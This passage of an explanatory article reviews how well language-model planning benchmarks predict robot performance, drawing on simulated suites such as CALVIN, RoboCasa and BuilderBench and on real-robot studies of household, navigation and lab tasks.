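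Long sequences made these problems worse. In a collection called CALVIN, the agent has to reach five goals in order, each starting from the state the previous one left behind. Five of the ten models reached the first goal in seven or eight of their ten sequences, but the ten models together completed only nine of 100 sequences. In one sequence, a block that DeepSeek's model was carrying fell back to the table. The model spent 11 rounds retrieving it and finished after 37 rounds, while Opus needed 18. In Blocksworld terms, the fact "the hand holds the block" became false without an action that deletes it.

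The models did worst on the tasks closest to ALFRED's. Of ten simulated RoboCasa kitchen tasks that required controlling a robot, Astra completed one and Gemini 4 Argon two, although they had been by far the best at the household planning tasks. No model completed any of the five household activities from BEHAVIOR-1K. DeepSeek's model located an object in four of them but never held one.

### The simulated body that never sat down

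No model completed any of the Arena's eight sitting tasks, although each attempt could use up to 101 rounds and two million tokens, far more than a household task allows. These eight tasks accounted for 64% of the tokens Astra used on failed planning attempts.

Most of Astra's and Gemini 4 Argon's failures came at the end of the task. Astra got within 20 cm of the seat and issued the sit command in five of the eight tasks, and Gemini did so in seven. Fable never found the seat. In ALFRED, "put down" within reach of the counter is normally enough, but sitting requires the body to end up in the right position on the seat.

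The checker doesn't report which condition the agents missed, so it's hard to tell why they failed. The models may be bad at positioning a body, or the checker may require something nobody would guess, like the bathtub basin in the soap task. It would help to know whether a person using the same commands could complete the tasks.

### How much depends on the controller

Berman and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on kitchen tasks with a simulated arm, such as putting a plate on a stove. When the models directed every movement, they completed 0 to 5.5% of the tasks. They did far better when they could supervise a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network trained to turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements.

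However, every model did worse on the 40 familiar tasks than the network did alone, because the models overrode good movements. On three new tasks that the network couldn't do, the strongest models had some success. When models controlled the robot directly, adding a movable marker that reported which object it was on, and how far away, raised Mythos Preview's success on ten tasks from 6% to 32%. Berman and colleagues conclude that a score in robotics depends as much on the body and the controls as on the model.

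*LogLook* (2026) shows that a planner's score can depend on how the robot's arm is moved. Its language-model planner completed 92.6% of 256 simulated attempts when a conventional program worked out the arm's path, and 81.2% of 128 when a trained network moved the arm. The attempts weren't all the same, but the gap is too large to be easily explained by chance. Of the 19 failures with the conventional program, 15 happened because the program found no path for the arm. The other four came from the planner's decisions, memory or perception.

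Better planning can still help when the controller stays the same. In *Recover, Don't Just Continue*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to identify why a step had failed and give the arm's unchanged controller smaller, more specific instructions. This raised the success rate on longer simulated tasks by 5 to 6 percentage points.

### Blocks that can fall over

In Blocksworld, a block stays wherever the hand puts it. *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) adds gravity and friction. The agent controls a simulated arm with a two-fingered gripper and has to build a given structure out of 4 cm cubes. It receives the positions of the cubes as text and can use commands such as "pick and place" or move the arm in small steps.

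One of the 51 tasks is to build a T from three cubes, with one at the bottom and two side by side on top. The centre of each top cube is 2 cm from the centre of the base, directly above the base's edge, so each top cube is on the point of tipping over. Turning the base by 45 degrees solves this, because its corners then reach $4\sqrt{2}/2 \approx 2.8$ cm from the centre and keep both top cubes stable. Other tasks require a temporary support or a counterweight.

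Ghugare and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were among the strongest models available in March 2026. With Reflexion and three tries at each task, the agents solved over 90% of the easy tasks, which mostly require picking cubes up and placing them in a sensible order. Nearly all of the agents failed all 27 hard tasks, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash with Reflexion, solved two.

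Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach describe in *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* how Opus 4.6 failed to build the T. It kept placing the top cube in the obvious way, and the cube kept sliding off. The model concluded that two cubes out of three was the most anyone could achieve. Its notes mentioned "angling" a cube as an unlikely possibility, but it never tried this. In another task, it repeatedly tried to put a cube where there already was one, an ordinary planning mistake that would also break a precondition in Blocksworld.

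The models did well on the easy tasks, which are the closest to Blocksworld, so skill at ordering moves seems to carry over to a world with physics, as long as a program handles the grasping. The hard tasks require the agent to discover something the instructions don't mention. Ghugare and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to a lack of exploration, and the T is a good example. But they ran each agent only once per task and tested few ways of setting up the agents. Stronger models have come out since, so these results don't show what the best models can do now.

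### Robots in real homes and labs

Rivière and Denain rated six household tasks in February 2026, using the best robot they could find for each.

| Task | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | One company reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | A robot tidied rooms in homes it had not trained in, but often failed on the first try |
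| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Robots have loaded dishwashers and wiped counters, but none has done the whole job |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot has taken the bag out of an indoor bin or closed it |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | A robot spilled water and poured it on leaves |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Robots have cooked meat and made a sandwich, but none has made pasta or a salad |

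The order has little to do with how hard the tasks are to plan. Folding a T-shirt takes almost no planning in the Blocksworld sense, yet robots still fail to fold one pair of jeans in four. Rivière and Denain also found that robots had barely used kitchen appliances other than dishwashers, and gave closing a microwave as an example. "Put a heated apple in the fridge", a routine task in ALFRED, was therefore probably at or beyond the limit of what real robots had shown they could do.

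The ratings mostly concern robots with networks trained on specific tasks. A few studies show more directly how plans fail, because they put a language-model planner in charge of a real robot. *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026) tested a service robot on ten tasks in a laboratory copy of a competition arena. The planner wrote a correct plan for each task, but the robot completed only six. Most of the failures happened because the robot did not recognise an object or a person, and another happened because it lost track of its position and stopped in the wrong place. None of the failures came from handling objects.

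Korchemnyi and colleagues also ran their household planner on a real robot, which completed 12 of 15 tasks. Some attempts failed even though the plan was correct, because the robot couldn't find the object, failed to pick it up or dropped it. The system couldn't replan after such an error, so the attempt ended.

Berman and colleagues had models steer a real four-legged robot once around an office hallway using only its camera, while the robot's own controller handled the walking. Every model failed. Some missed an opening where they should have turned, and others wrongly concluded that they had already turned. In a separate run, Opus 4.6 detected a small trash can, misjudged it as out of the way, and walked the robot into it. ALFWorld doesn't test this kind of navigation, because a model there moves with commands such as "go to countertop 1."

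### What would show that a planning score is a forecast

A robot's success rate is the probability that the plan is right multiplied by the probability that the robot carries out a right plan (ignoring lucky successes with a wrong one). In the service-robot study, all 10 plans were right and the robot carried out 6 of them, so a better planner could not have raised the success rate unless it also helped the robot recover from its mistakes. If a robot carries out 60% of correct plans, raising the planning score from 90% to 100% raises its success rate by only six percentage points.

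A proper test would connect each of several models with known household-planning scores to the same robot, with the same cameras and controller. Each model would attempt the same chores in homes that none of them had seen. If the models that scored higher in simulation also did better on the robot, by roughly the predicted amount, the score would be a useful forecast. Reliably telling a model that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time would take nearly 400 attempts with each, far more than the 10 or 15 in the studies above.

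The closest evidence comes from simulation. The Arena's ten models rank in a similar order on its 40 household planning tasks and on its manipulation tasks, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical orders). This suggests that models that are better at one tend to be better at the other, and that a household score can help to choose between models. The score doesn't predict how often a robot would succeed, since even the models that did best on the household tasks completed fewer than half of the manipulation tasks.

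Berman and colleagues compared simulation with reality on one navigation task, in which the robot had to find a table marked with a blue X and walk up to it. Many models stopped more than a metre short, which was the most common mistake in both settings. This is encouraging for simulated tests of navigation, but the comparison included only a few real runs and no grasping.
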